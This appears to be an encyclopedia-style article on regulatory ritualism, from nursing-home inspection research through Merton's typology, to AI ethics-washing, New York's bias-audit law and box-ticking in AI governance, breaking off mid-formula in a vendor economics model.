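# Regulatory ritualism and AI ethics-washing

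## What regulatory ritualism means

Regulatory ritualism is accepting the institutionalized means of securing a regulatory goal while losing focus on the goal itself. For example, a nursing home might keep immaculate care plans in a cabinet but leave its residents unwashed. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite developed the idea from research on nursing-home inspection in the United States, England and Australia, and the international lawyer Hilary Charlesworth applied it to human rights. Critics of the AI industry make a similar-sounding complaint about ethics-washing, which is displaying ethical principles, offices or reviews to gain credit or avert regulation without changing conduct. The nursing-home researchers were not writing about AI, so applying their 2007 account to it is an inference from their definition, which has less clear boundaries than its one-line form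 suggests.

The idea's institutional home is the Australian National University, where John and Valerie Braithwaite set up the Regulatory Institutions Network in 2000 to bring lawyers, psychologists, criminologists and others together to study regulation (Drahos, *Regulatory Theory*, 2017). Much of the work on responsive regulation comes from the network, now called the School of Regulation and Global Governance. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite first set out that theory in full in 1992. Under it, a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to tougher measures only when persuasion fails. The regulatory pyramid shows this order, with persuasion at the broad base, penalties higher up, and loss of a licence or closure of the business at the peak. Punishment should work better on people whom the regulator first tried to persuade, and persuasion should work better when everyone can see that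 coercion follows if it fails. Ritualism is a problem for this scheme because a nursing home that complies only on paper can pass for a success of persuasion, so nobody sees a reason to escalate.

### Merton's grid

The concept comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who asked in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) how a society's structure could push people to break its rules. He distinguished a culture's goals, above all wealth in the America of his day, from the means it approves for reaching them. People can accept or reject either one, or replace both with new ones, which gives five adaptations. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) applied these adaptations "with only a little distortion" to a regulator's goals instead of a society's.

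| Adaptation | Goal | Approved means | A nursing home facing its regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts | Endorses the goal and takes the recommended path to it |
| Innovation | Accepts | Rejects | Pursues the agreed goal by new methods |
| Ritualism | Rejects | Accepts | Keeps to the path and loses sight of the goal |
| Retreatism | Rejects | Rejects | Gives up on both, like some of the worst homes in the study |
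| Rebellion | Replaces | Replaces | Switches to other goals and means, most visibly when the agency changes its standards |

In 2007, Braithwaite and colleagues defined ritualism as accepting the procedures set up to achieve a regulator's goals while "losing all focus" on meeting the goals themselves.

The small distortion matters more than it seems. Merton's ritualist once held the goal and dropped it as out of reach, but kept following the rules, having thoroughly absorbed them. In regulation, the goal belongs to the regulator, and a company under inspection may never have shared it. Such a company can still have excellent reasons to comply outwardly, and those reasons may not be innocent.

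### Five postures and a bar

Merton's grid classifies conduct, while Valerie Braithwaite studied the attitudes behind it. She used surveys of nursing directors and taxpayers, and a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together. She identified five motivational postures, which are stances that a regulated person or body takes towards a regulator. Braithwaite and colleagues explain them using the example of a regulator who wants a nursing home to jump over a bar.

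Care home managers can respond to a rule in several ways. A committed manager does as much as possible, even beyond what the rule requires, while a capitulating manager does just enough to comply. A resister disputes the regulator's right to impose the rule and says what it should require if it is to benefit residents. A disengaged manager wonders what regulators will come up with next and ignores it. A game-player takes legal advice. The lawyers may say that the rule requires less than the regulator thinks and does not apply until, say, 2008. By then the home may have exchanged its licence for one as an assisted-living facility, which the rule does not cover.

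Two of these postures are ritualistic. The authors call capitulation the "heartland" of ritualism in nursing-home regulation and game-playing its "cutting edge". They do not explain the metaphors, but readers can infer the meaning from their descriptions of the two postures.

Capitulation means surrendering to the letter of a rule without fully embracing its spirit. Its ritualism shows only after a manager has met the standard. A committed manager keeps working at it because he or she believes in it, while a capitulating manager stops there and starts again when the next inspector complains, a pattern of "roller-coaster or yo-yo compliance". Capitulation is central to ritualism partly because it was so common. It was the dominant posture among managers, especially American ones, so long as other homes faced the same standard and the payment system covered the cost. Large American chains encouraged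 it, and some taped the closing meetings with inspectors so that they could counsel any manager heard arguing.

Game-playing was less central in nursing homes than in tax or company law, and Valerie Braithwaite found it later than the other four. American homes had to code each resident's condition in a standard data set, and a specialist nurse could shade the codes up or down to raise payments and reduce the regulatory burden. Flagrant shading would have been fraud that an energetic inspector could spot, so the gaming had to be imaginative and subtle.

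In a note matching the postures to Merton's grid, the authors liken commitment to conformity, resistance to rebellion, and disengagement to retreatism, and they treat game-playing as a form of ritualism. They give no match for capitulation, supposedly the central case of ritualism. They also report that Valerie Braithwaite's newer work groups capitulation with commitment, and game-playing with disengagement. Her later scheme therefore separates the two ritualistic postures, which suggests that "ritualism" covers two rather different things.

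Merton meant these categories to describe how people act in particular roles and situations, not permanent types of person. Braithwaite and colleagues likewise hold that the same manager is committed at some moments and plays games at others, and that an organization can contain several postures at once. For example, a company may employ a committed safety engineer who tries to uphold the rules and a lawyer who games them.

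### Sincere and strategic ritualism

The ritualist Merton describes most fully is an honest one. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, traced how a bureaucracy produces such people. An effective bureaucracy needs reliable officials, so it trains them in strict devotion to the rules. They come to treat the rules as absolutes, detached from any purpose. They then adapt badly to cases that the rule-makers did not foresee, and the discipline that generally makes the office efficient causes it to fail in those cases.

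Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence, and the naturalization bureau ruled that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence. He had travelled on an American-flagged ship to a base in territory that Americans had explored and claimed. The bureau replied that it could not assume the base was American soil, because that would intrude on an international question. No one in this case was lying, and Merton thought that people inside such an organization seldom fully see the problem, because the rules still mean something to them.

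Sincere ritualists therefore need only believe that their job requires following the procedure, and intend to follow it. They need no view on whether the goal is being met. Merton even allowed that they might sincerely profess the goal. He thought ritualism could come with a "mythology" that makes the old routines look as if they still serve their purpose, and that ritual had gone furthest where nobody felt the need for one.

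The strategic ritualist realises, or at least strongly suspects, that the procedure will not deliver the goal, but professes the goal anyway and intends an audience to take the procedure as proof of good faith. Braithwaite and colleagues describe politicians who would prefer to deregulate but face voters who demand more regulation, and so favour rules that look tough and change little. Power helps, because someone with lawyers and access to ministers can shape the procedures as well as follow them.

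The 2007 definition fits game-players only with some stretching. "Losing all focus" describes Merton's official well, but it is an odd description of people whom the same authors credit with "disarming acuity and clarity of purpose". A firm that games a safety rule may watch the rule's goal very closely so that it can avoid paying to meet it. Judged by the firm's own goal of profit, its conduct can look more like Merton's innovation, which keeps the goal and discards the approved route, than like his ritualism. Still, the authors plainly mean to include game-players, and the concept is coherent if one reads it as a description of conduct. People continue to carry out the procedures, but nothing in the way they do so is directed at the goal any longer, whether through habit or by design.

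On that reading, accusing an organization of ritualism does not imply that it is dishonest, whereas accusing it of ethics-washing does, because ethics-washing is by definition done to gain credit or avert regulation. Strategic ritualism therefore comes close to ethics-washing, while sincere ritualism falls outside the definition. This comparison is also an inference from the two definitions, and the nursing-home researchers do not make it themselves.

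The difference hardly matters at the base of the pyramid. Skilled inspectors speak to a capitulating or game-playing manager as though the manager were committed, even when they know better, because they want to reinforce commitment. The difference matters when talk fails. On this account, disengaged managers, and sometimes game-players, leave a regulator with little option but to take away their power to operate. A sincere ritualist might respond to evidence that the procedure does not work, though Merton gives grounds for doubting even this, because officials take pride in their routines and are promoted for keeping to the rules.

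### What ritualism is not

Open defiance is the easiest related behaviour to distinguish from ritualism. Resisters argue with inspectors and complain to the inspectors' superiors, so the regulator knows they object. The nursing-home data suggest that many of them start to cooperate when inspectors listen and sometimes concede a point. Ritualists raise no objection, so a regulator can fail to notice them for years.

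A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it should be controlling, whereas ritualism can be widespread even when no company has influenced the inspectors. Australia's experience shows the difference. Braithwaite and colleagues found that capture explained little in the late 1980s, even though people often moved between jobs in government and industry. In the 1990s the industry did capture the policy process, and for a few years the government dismantled enforcement and gave up unannounced inspections. Scandal then damaged the ministers in charge, and governments reversed most of the cuts, but ritualism persisted. Capture and ritualism can still occur together, since a captured agency has good reason to accept a ritual. (Valerie Braithwaite's first study of postures used "capture" differently, for a home captured by its regulator, which she now calls capitulation.)

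Honest effort that fails is harder to distinguish from ritualism, because the results look the same from a distance. Such effort can fail because the goal is difficult or because the rules rest on a mistaken theory of what will work. It differs from ritualism in that people are still trying to achieve the goal, which shows in what they do once they learn that the procedure has failed.

Three invented cases test these boundaries. Suppose a rule requires food factories to log their refrigerator temperatures twice a day, with the goal of preventing food poisoning.

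In one factory, a clerk records a thermometer reading twice a day without fail. The thermometer stuck at four degrees three weeks ago, and the clerk has written "four" ever since, believing the job well done. This is ritualism in Merton's sense, and it involves no deceit. But the real ritualist seems to be the factory, which gave the clerk a form without ever explaining what it was for. This fits Merton's view that the categories attach to roles.

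The executive in charge of another factory knows that the refrigerators run warm every afternoon, when the loading doors stand open. The rule does not specify when to take readings, so the executive schedules them for six in the morning and eleven at night, then cites a log with no warm readings when asking the ministry to drop surprise inspections. This ritualism is strategic because the executive follows the rule to the letter in order to mislead. If the executive had ordered staff to invent the readings, it would be fraud instead, because a person who fakes a procedure has stopped accepting it.

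Suppose a diligent firm keeps its temperature log, replaces faulty thermometers and tests its food, but forty customers still fall ill because listeria grows in the cold. The firm has failed to keep its food safe, but it has not been ritualistic, and the fault may lie in the rule. If a year later it has done nothing about listeria and answers every question by producing its perfect log, it has become ritualistic, even though nobody decided that it should.

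An inspector who reads only the logs will find all three factories' records in order. To tell the factories apart, the inspector would have to confront each one about its failure and return later to see what had changed. To determine whether the executive was scheming or merely careless, the inspector would also need evidence of what the executive knew when choosing the hours.

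## How ritualism arises: the evidence from nursing homes

Paperwork alone cannot distinguish a ritualistic nursing home from a good one, so Braithwaite and colleagues accompanied inspectors on their visits. From the late 1980s to 2006 they observed all or much of 157 inspections in the United States (52), Australia (69) and England. American state officials usually chose which inspections the researchers could see. To guard against a biased selection, the researchers watched every inspection in Chicago during six weeks that they chose themselves. They also interviewed hundreds of inspectors and took the inspectors' training courses. In Australia they surveyed the heads of 410 randomly sampled homes, with a response rate of 96%, and surveyed them again after a second inspection two years later.

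Such close contact sometimes changed what the researchers were studying. At the end of one American visit, John Braithwaite asked why the home had not failed a whole standard when its medication error rate was 9.7%. The inspectors corrected the rate to 7.8%, realised that any rate above 5% should have meant failure, and rushed to change their report.

The study has other limits. The researchers did not run randomized trials of different ways to regulate. Two of them had advised the Australian government on nursing homes in each of three decades, so they had a stake in one of the systems they compared. The research team also did not set out to test whether ritualism was the usual response to regulation. They drew that idea from their data, so it is a well-informed hypothesis.

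### Ten types of ritualism

They ended up with ten types, and many of their examples fit two or three at once.

| Type of ritualism | What people do |
|---|---|
| Rule | Answer a problem by writing another rule |
| Objectivity | Measure what they can count, where a subjective judgement would do more for care |
| Documentation | Get the records right and the care wrong |
| Protocol | Follow a set procedure even when it makes results worse |
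| Random sampling | Pick residents at random and pass over problems in plain sight |
| Scientific | Inspect badly while imitating good science |
| Legal | Keep to the letter of the law and not its spirit |
| Technological | Fix on a technology that misses the problem |
| Participatory | Hold consultations that alienate or bore the people they consult |
| Market | Keep faith in free markets even where these reduce welfare |

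In 1988, staff at an Australian nursing home engaged in documentation ritualism when they wrote care plans for 105 residents over a single weekend, between a visit by state inspectors on Friday and a federal inspection due on Monday. Protocol ritualism can look more like diligence. If inspectors assess an activities programme by counting who attends, managers learn to have sleeping residents wheeled in, which raises attendance but makes the programme worse for the residents who are awake.

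### From scandal to paperwork

Rule ritualism often begins with a scandal. Suppose journalists expose a run of medication errors. Consumer groups want a quick, concrete result to show their members and donors, and the cheapest one a politician can offer is a new rule, usually one that requires staff to keep more medication records. The rule costs the state almost nothing because the government typically doesn't fund extra inspection time. Inspectors add it to their list and spend a little less time on everything else, including the rules that the same groups won in earlier years. Major scandals are rare, so the minister may well leave office before anyone finds out whether the rule worked.

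The rule then produces paperwork at every level. The head of the agency wants reports that will reassure ministers, so inspectors want proof that homes meet the standards. Inspectors press managers for this proof, managers press nurses, and nurses press the care assistants, who fill in the forms. Braithwaite and colleagues call this a "chain of comfort". The phrase echoes Michael Power's "ritual of comfort", his term for a check, such as an audit, that reassures its audience whether or not it controls anything. Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that a society can invest so heavily in shallow checking that it neglects better ways of finding out what is going on.

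Nursing homes also ask for more rules. A home that fails a broad standard will complain that a similar home passed, and its trade association will ask for a tighter definition. Consumer groups agree because they think vague standards are unenforceable. Lawyers are trained to distrust vagueness, and the scientists who advise the government want every inspector to measure the same thing in the same way. So one standard becomes two, and each of those may later split again. The researchers pieced this sequence together from many observations and do not follow any single rule through all of it, but the result is easy to document. By 1986 American homes faced over 500 federal standards, and with state rules added, inspectors in most states were checking about a thousand.

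### The reliability paradox

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, argued that the precision of the American standards made inspections less consistent, and that Australia got more consistent results from 31 broad standards, such as whether a home provided a "homelike environment". They had expected the broad standards to be hopelessly unreliable and were rather embarrassed by them when talking to American regulators.

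To test them, a nurse working for the researchers visited 50 Australian homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, without discussing it first. They then compared ratings and tried to persuade each other. They agreed on the standard for a homelike environment in 88% of homes before talking and 94% afterwards.

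Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who pass nearly every home will usually agree by luck. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two inspectors each pass nine homes in ten at random, they will both pass 81% of homes and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In the Australian study, kappa was high, ranging from 0.77 to 0.89 for the homelike environment and from 0.83 to 0.87 for the proper use of restraints.

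The most striking figures, 0.93 before discussion and 0.96 after it, are for a home's total score across all 31 standards. The 2007 book calls these kappas too, but the 1995 article calls them reliability coefficients, which seems more accurate because kappa measures agreement on categories and these are totals. Totals also hide some disagreement, since two raters can reach the same total when one scores the home higher on privacy and the other scores it higher on food. The 0.93 is the fairer test of independent judgement because it comes from ratings made before discussion.

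The American results looked much worse. In one study, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies between them, but agreed on only 8%. In Tennessee, a second team visiting 21 homes after a one-day interval cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first team had cited. Agreement was much higher in a study of 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams were present at the same time and 58% of the deficiencies appeared on both lists.

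These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian ones, because the American figures count only the faults that someone cited, whereas the Australian figures also count the standards that both sides passed. Two teams that each cite ten of 500 standards, with none in common, still agree on 96% of them, although their kappa is about zero. By a rough calculation, the 58% overlap corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7, which is not far below the Australian figure for a homelike environment. The 58% also comes from the American study whose timing most resembles the Australian one. The gap between the countries may therefore be a good deal smaller than it appears from the percentages.

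Braithwaite and colleagues warn that the difference "may simply not have been true". None of the studies was large, and all had design flaws. The Australian test covered only two states, and they suspected that inspectors in different states applied the standards differently. They would still be surprised if the difference were not real, because their observations of inspectors also supported it.

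Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors found a problem first and then searched the code for a rule to cite. Depending on how hard they looked, they might find one, two or three, and one inspector admitted that they might find none "and have to mush it in". They forgot some rules entirely. One Chicago team thought a home's food problems were so serious that they needed a specialist, but it had to file its report on time, so it passed the home on every dietary standard. Two weeks later a dietician went in and failed the home on many of the same standards. The long rulebook gave inspectors more discretion because they could choose which rules to use. Australian teams sat down together and listed the evidence for and against the home on each of 31 standards, and if they lacked evidence on one, they had to go and get it.

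The best support for this explanation may come from within the United States. Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that researchers in Wisconsin had professionals rate homes on just 11 criteria, and the ratings agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.78. Yet scores on a later version of the measure were almost unrelated to the number of citations that government inspectors issued, with a correlation of 0.12 across 65 homes. This suggests that the Australian result was not just a matter of national culture, although it does not prove that the long rulebook was to blame.

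### What the records hid

Inspectors can rate homes consistently and still be wrong if they rely on false records. Frail people who lie too long in one position develop pressure sores, so homes plan to turn them every two hours. Bates-Jensen and colleagues (2003) checked whether American homes did so. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, the study found that staff had recorded two-hourly turning for 95% of the residents at risk, but failed to move 78% of residents even every three hours. A systematic review, *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, adds that the study tracked the movement of 329 residents in 16 homes with wireless monitors on their thighs. Homes with good official scores for pressure sores gave much the same care as homes with bad ones, so a family choosing a home by its score could easily have been misled.

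Turning residents every two hours may not prevent pressure sores, even when staff do it faithfully. Sharp, Schulz Moore and McLaws (2019), in *Two-Hourly Repositioning for Prevention of Pressure Ulcers in the Elderly*, examined the medical records of 80 residents of Australian homes in the last week of life. Of the 73 whom staff had identified as at risk and put on two-hourly turning day and night, 25 died with at least one pressure sore. If the turning took place, homes may be keeping up a procedure that often fails. Inferring from the definition, this would be protocol ritualism if they no longer asked whether the procedure worked. But the American findings are a good reason not to assume that the recorded turns took place.

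Schnelle and colleagues (2003) found a similar gap in a study of 779 residents in 30 American homes. Among residents able to report their care accurately, those whose records showed that they were on a schedule of help with using the toilet received no more help than the others. Residents who got help three or four times a day were more than twice as likely to be able to stand unaided as those who got none. Braithwaite and colleagues suspect that staff helped the people who were easiest to help. Schnelle and colleagues more charitably concluded that staff were using the wrong criteria to decide who should be on the schedule.

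Nursing home staff were supposed to untie physical restraints every two hours and reposition the resident. In one study, researchers put an invisible fluorescent mark in the centre of each knot, then used a light to check whether anyone had untied it. In most cases nobody had, although the records showed a release. Inspectors in the 1980s did the same with felt pens and usually got the same result. One old woman covered the mark with her hand once she realised the inspector had put it there to help her.

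Much of this is plain fraud by care assistants. The ritualists are the managers and officials who collect the records without checking them. They also do little to deter lying. Some homes invented minutes for infection-control committees that had never met, and in one case the minutes discussed a resident who had died a year earlier. Inspectors who noticed would cite the home for failing to hold the meeting, just as they would have if it had produced no minutes.

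In 2007 some homes hoped that technology would close the gap. A handheld device would beep when a resident was due for turning and alert a supervisor if the care assistant did nothing. State inspectors could then check every resident's care without leaving their offices. A dozen homes in Michigan were trying such a system in 2006. Its supporters thought it would free nurses from paperwork and make smaller, homelier buildings practical, but owners were more interested in claiming all the payments they were owed.

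Braithwaite and colleagues saw promise in this but feared technological ritualism. A busy assistant might press "done" at the beep, intending to turn the resident in a minute or two, and the habit could spread until the system was producing "utterly false rituals of cyber-comfort". They based this prediction on how staff already treated paper records. They expected assistants to undermine the devices unless the assistants' jobs improved. American care assistants earned less on average than fast-food workers, and their turnover was about 100% a year.

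### The remedies and their later record

The proposed remedy for ritualism starts with a short list of broad standards that inspectors judge by the results for residents. Managers of Australian nursing home chains objected that this was arbitrary, because the same food could pass in one home and fail in another. The researchers saw no inconsistency if residents liked the food in the first home but not in the second. Inspectors may never agree on what tastes good, but they can find out whether residents enjoy their meals.

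Judging by results also spares inspectors from enforcing rules that defeat their own purpose. One Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which was against the rules. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either of them would have been upsetting. The inspector let it pass but warned the managers that a colleague might not.

Broad standards leave a lot to judgement, so the authors want inspectors to discuss their evidence with residents, staff and each other until they share a sense of what good care looks like. They would keep detailed protocols mainly for homes that fail an initial check, or for cases where the government pays for the extra inspection hours. They also endorse older inspectors' advice not to take ticked boxes too seriously, and to "kick the tyres".

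The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The Australian study showed that inspectors agreed with each other, but not that residents were better off. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that consistent ratings can still be wrong, just as a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives the same wrong answer every time. They also asked nursing directors to rate their own homes, and the directors' total scores correlated at 0.88 with the inspectors' scores. But the directors did this soon after an inspection, so they may have absorbed the inspectors' views.

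Restraint is a more encouraging case, but an awkward one, because the improvement came in the United States, the most ritualistic of the three countries. American homes physically restrained 42% of residents in the late 1980s and 4% by the end of the study. Braithwaite and colleagues give much of the credit to a campaign by consumer groups, researchers and reform-minded homes, which showed staff that they could untie people safely. Enforcement was falling for much of this time, so tougher penalties are an unlikely explanation. However, Congress had also passed a major nursing-home reform law in 1987, and the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the campaign and how much to the law.

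Australia did not keep its 31 standards for long. In 1995 John Braithwaite complained in a memo to colleagues that some homes had not been inspected for more than three years. A conservative government then replaced the system with accreditation, under which homes assessed themselves before the assessors arrived. Assessors found homes compliant in over 99% of checks against expected outcomes, and the federal government closed only three homes in a decade. The authors criticised this weak enforcement in 2007, but admired the new emphasis on continuous improvement and thought Australia was laying a foundation for better care.

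A royal commission reported on the failures of Australian aged care in 2021. Those failures came more than twenty years after the government had dropped the 31 standards, so they are little evidence of whether the standards worked. They do count against the authors' hopes for accreditation. They also expose a weakness in the remedy, which depends on governments continuing to pay for inspectors and support them after a scandal has faded.

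Valerie Braithwaite later joined the expert panel advising on a new regulatory model. In the Australian Department of Health's video *Valerie Braithwaite on relational regulation*, from when the model was still a proposal, she again argues for dialogue, without discussing whether the commission's findings undermine the earlier remedies. She says one resident may want quiet and another a home full of noisy young people, and no law can settle that, so staff, families and regulators have to ask. She also wants the regulator to step in, with "boots on the ground" and more powers than before, if a home shuts a resident out of the meeting that plans his or her care. The new model's success will therefore depend partly on how often inspectors visit, which was already a problem under the old one by 1995.

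## AI ethics principles and audits

Technology companies, governments and non-profit groups published many sets of ethical principles for AI in 2018 and 2019, and critics accused the companies of ethics-washing almost at once. In 2018 the technology-policy researcher Ben Wagner warned that firms were using ethics to escape regulation. A year later Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued that principles alone could not guarantee ethical AI. Medicine also has broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping patients, and professional bodies and courts can hold them to it. AI developers lacked both the shared aim and the oversight. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites a 2019 survey of 84 sets of guidelines, which had high-level principles in common but differed in how they defined them and almost never included any means of enforcement.

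Accusations of ethics-washing have continued since the boom in AI ethics principles ended. In March 2026 the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, described ethics-washing as appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a British quality label). He compared it to "getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor", which implies deceit. Some researchers prefer to leave motives out of the definition and say a company is ethics-washing whenever it advertises a commitment to ethics but does not sufficiently act on it. Outsiders can check conduct more easily than motives, but this definition also covers sincere ritualists, who do not intend to deceive anyone.

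### Are AI principles a ritual?

The 2007 definition could support an argument that AI principles are ritualistic, although the nursing-home researchers did not make that argument themselves. The argument would be that companies and the public share a goal, such as AI that treats people fairly, and that published principles are an accepted means of reaching it, but that companies follow the principles and have lost sight of the goal. Each of these claims is open to dispute.

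People who share an ethical goal may agree on little more than the word for it. A "fair" hiring tool, for example, could select men and women at the same rate or make equally few mistakes about each, but often it cannot do both. It is also not obvious that principles a company chose for itself serve a regulatory goal, since no regulator stands behind them. This objection is serious, but the public can hold a goal without an agency to enforce it. Merton's goals belonged to a whole culture, and in 2024 John Braithwaite wrote of the ritualism of governments that promise climate cuts or aid and then fail to deliver, although no regulator can compel them. Without an agency, however, nobody has the job of asking for results and escalating when none appear.

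Calling principles a means is also odd, because a principle such as "be fair" is a goal, not a procedure that someone could go through the motions of. Companies build procedures around their principles, such as ethics offices, review boards and documentation. A company that only publishes principles has made a promise without performing a ritual.

Companies also sometimes abandon the procedures themselves. Some set up and advertised ethics offices but later closed them, or dismissed whole teams of researchers who studied the effects of AI on society. Critics may fairly call this ethics-washing, but it is not ritualism, because a ritualist keeps following the procedure. In Merton's typology, a company that drops both the office and its purpose is closer to retreatism.

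The hardest part of identifying ritualism in AI ethics is showing that an organization has lost sight of the goal. A wireless monitor can show whether nursing home staff turn residents in bed, but no monitor measures respect for a person's autonomy. Some harms from AI are easy to count, however, such as how often a hiring tool rejects women. Even qualities that can't be counted can be judged consistently. Australian inspectors who visited nursing homes agreed closely about how "homelike" they were, which suggests that AI ethics may lack inspectors more than it lacks measures.

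The argument therefore works best against a company that keeps its ethics procedures running for years and never lets them alter a decision.

### Symbolic ethics offices

Outsiders can seldom watch those decisions, but they can ask what would happen if the ethics office closed. Researchers have built a test around this question from a 1971 theory of power inside organizations. Under that theory, a department has power if it helps the organization cope with uncertainty, if it is hard to replace, and if it is central, meaning that other departments' work is tied to it and would soon suffer without it. An ethics office that lacks this power is merely symbolic. An investigator would ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused approval, and whether engineers follow its instructions.

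On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external ethics council to advise on hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after protests about who was on it, and its engineers could carry on as before. The council would have failed even if it had lasted, because it was clearly designed without power, but it is a poor example of ritualism because nine days was too short for empty procedures to develop.

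Passing the test doesn't clear a company of ethics-washing. A powerful ethics office may have too few staff for the size of the firm, and managers may skip its reviews when a deadline is close or use it to hide misconduct. The researchers who proposed the test accept these limits, and also that a powerless office might do some good, even if it only puts up posters that make an engineer think. In practice, the company holds most of the information needed to apply the test, so the test is more useful to outsiders for deciding what to demand than for reaching a verdict.

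Some critics dismiss all such efforts in advance. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti called this "ethics bashing" in 2020 and argued that it confuses moral philosophy with companies' use of it, and that people need moral reasoning to say what is wrong with a product. Harcourt thinks disdain for ethics-washing is justified, but he objects to "us-washing", in which people condemn AI to avoid looking at themselves. He once saw a notice on a railway station's cash register telling staff to smile when they gave change, and he thinks that people, having invented smiling on demand, should not be surprised by chatbots that commiserate.

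The nursing-home inspectors often treated half-hearted managers as if they were committed, which suggests a more practical argument against blanket cynicism. If critics treat every ethics office as a sham, companies have little reason to build a good one.

### New York's bias audits

An audit can offer more assurance than a principle because someone outside the company checks the system. But a weak or ill-defined audit can also be used to make a system look accountable, a practice known as audit-washing. The best-studied setting where this could happen is New York City, which in July 2023 began to enforce Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must pay an independent auditor to examine it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

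The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's ratio is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 has complied. Other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer with a bad ratio has a good reason not to post it. The audits also leave out age. In 2023 a federal agency settled a case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, and the New York law would not have required an auditor to check for that.

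Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, because it applies only if they rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If two employers use identical software, the one that says it gives slightly more weight to the interview is exempt.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a similarly low number, 19 published audits in the law's first six months. The other 373 employers in the students' sample did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, or decided that theirs was not covered. Others may have done the audit and kept it private to avoid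 being sued. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a lawbreaker from an exempt employer. Nearly all the posted audits reported good ratios, above 0.8, but these results are hard to interpret because employers with worse ratios could choose not to post theirs.

The New York state comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Department officials also checked 32 employers' posted audits and found one problem,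 while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Rule ritualism fits best of the ten types of ritualism in the nursing-home study, and the ritualist would be the city. The city responded to a problem by writing a rule and then did little to inspect anyone, much as governments did after nursing-home scandals. Documentation ritualism fits less well, because many of the records were faulty or missing. Some employers may have practised legal ritualism by reducing the weight they gave a score to escape the law, but null compliance makes it impossible to count them. These classifications are inferences from the definitions.

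It could also have been an honest but badly run start, and what the city does now that it knows about the problems will help show which. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would examine the tools much more directly than reading a posted summary. Another law firm's briefing, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), reported that the department had a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Law firms earn money from clients who worry about enforcement, so a penalty against an employer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would be better evidence.

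### Box-ticking inside firms

Even a well-enforced rule depends on the engineers who carry it out. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a startup that held an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, but whose AI governance consisted mainly of what one governance officer knew and documents that colleagues rarely read. This comes close to symbolic compliance, which means adopting formal structures that satisfy a rule without materially changing practice or risk.

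In November 2025, eight of the startup's staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act. They liked the requirement to keep automatic logs, which would help them trace errors that customers reported. They saw little point in technical documentation or formal risk management, which they thought served auditors, and put both in a "Money Pit" category for high-effort, low-impact work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that people who experience a rule as box-ticking will treat it that way.

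The study is small, and Jarvers is the governance officer in question. The startup's products also fall outside the Act's high-risk category, so the staff were largely discussing duties that did not yet bind them. The workshop recorded an attitude that could lead to capitulation. The engineers may also be wrong about the paperwork, since a document that is tedious to write can still be what a regulator needs after someone gets hurt.

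In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies. They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and had made more of the work routine, but often lacked training and support from their employers. One limitation is that five of the nine authors work for Microsoft Research. A bigger one is that 106 of the studies relied at least partly on interviews and only two included controlled experiments. The literature therefore provides much better evidence of what practitioners say about their work than of whether that work makes anyone safer.

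Burnat and Davidson use an economic model to show how box-ticking could pay. A vendor sells an AI system to a customer and makes two choices: how easy the system is to audit, and how much to spend on making it less harmful. The customer then decides how closely to monitor it, and the regulator can penalize harm only if there is evidence. If the vendor ignored the customer's reaction, its best level of harm reduction would be:

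e = F × (p + Δ) ÷ k

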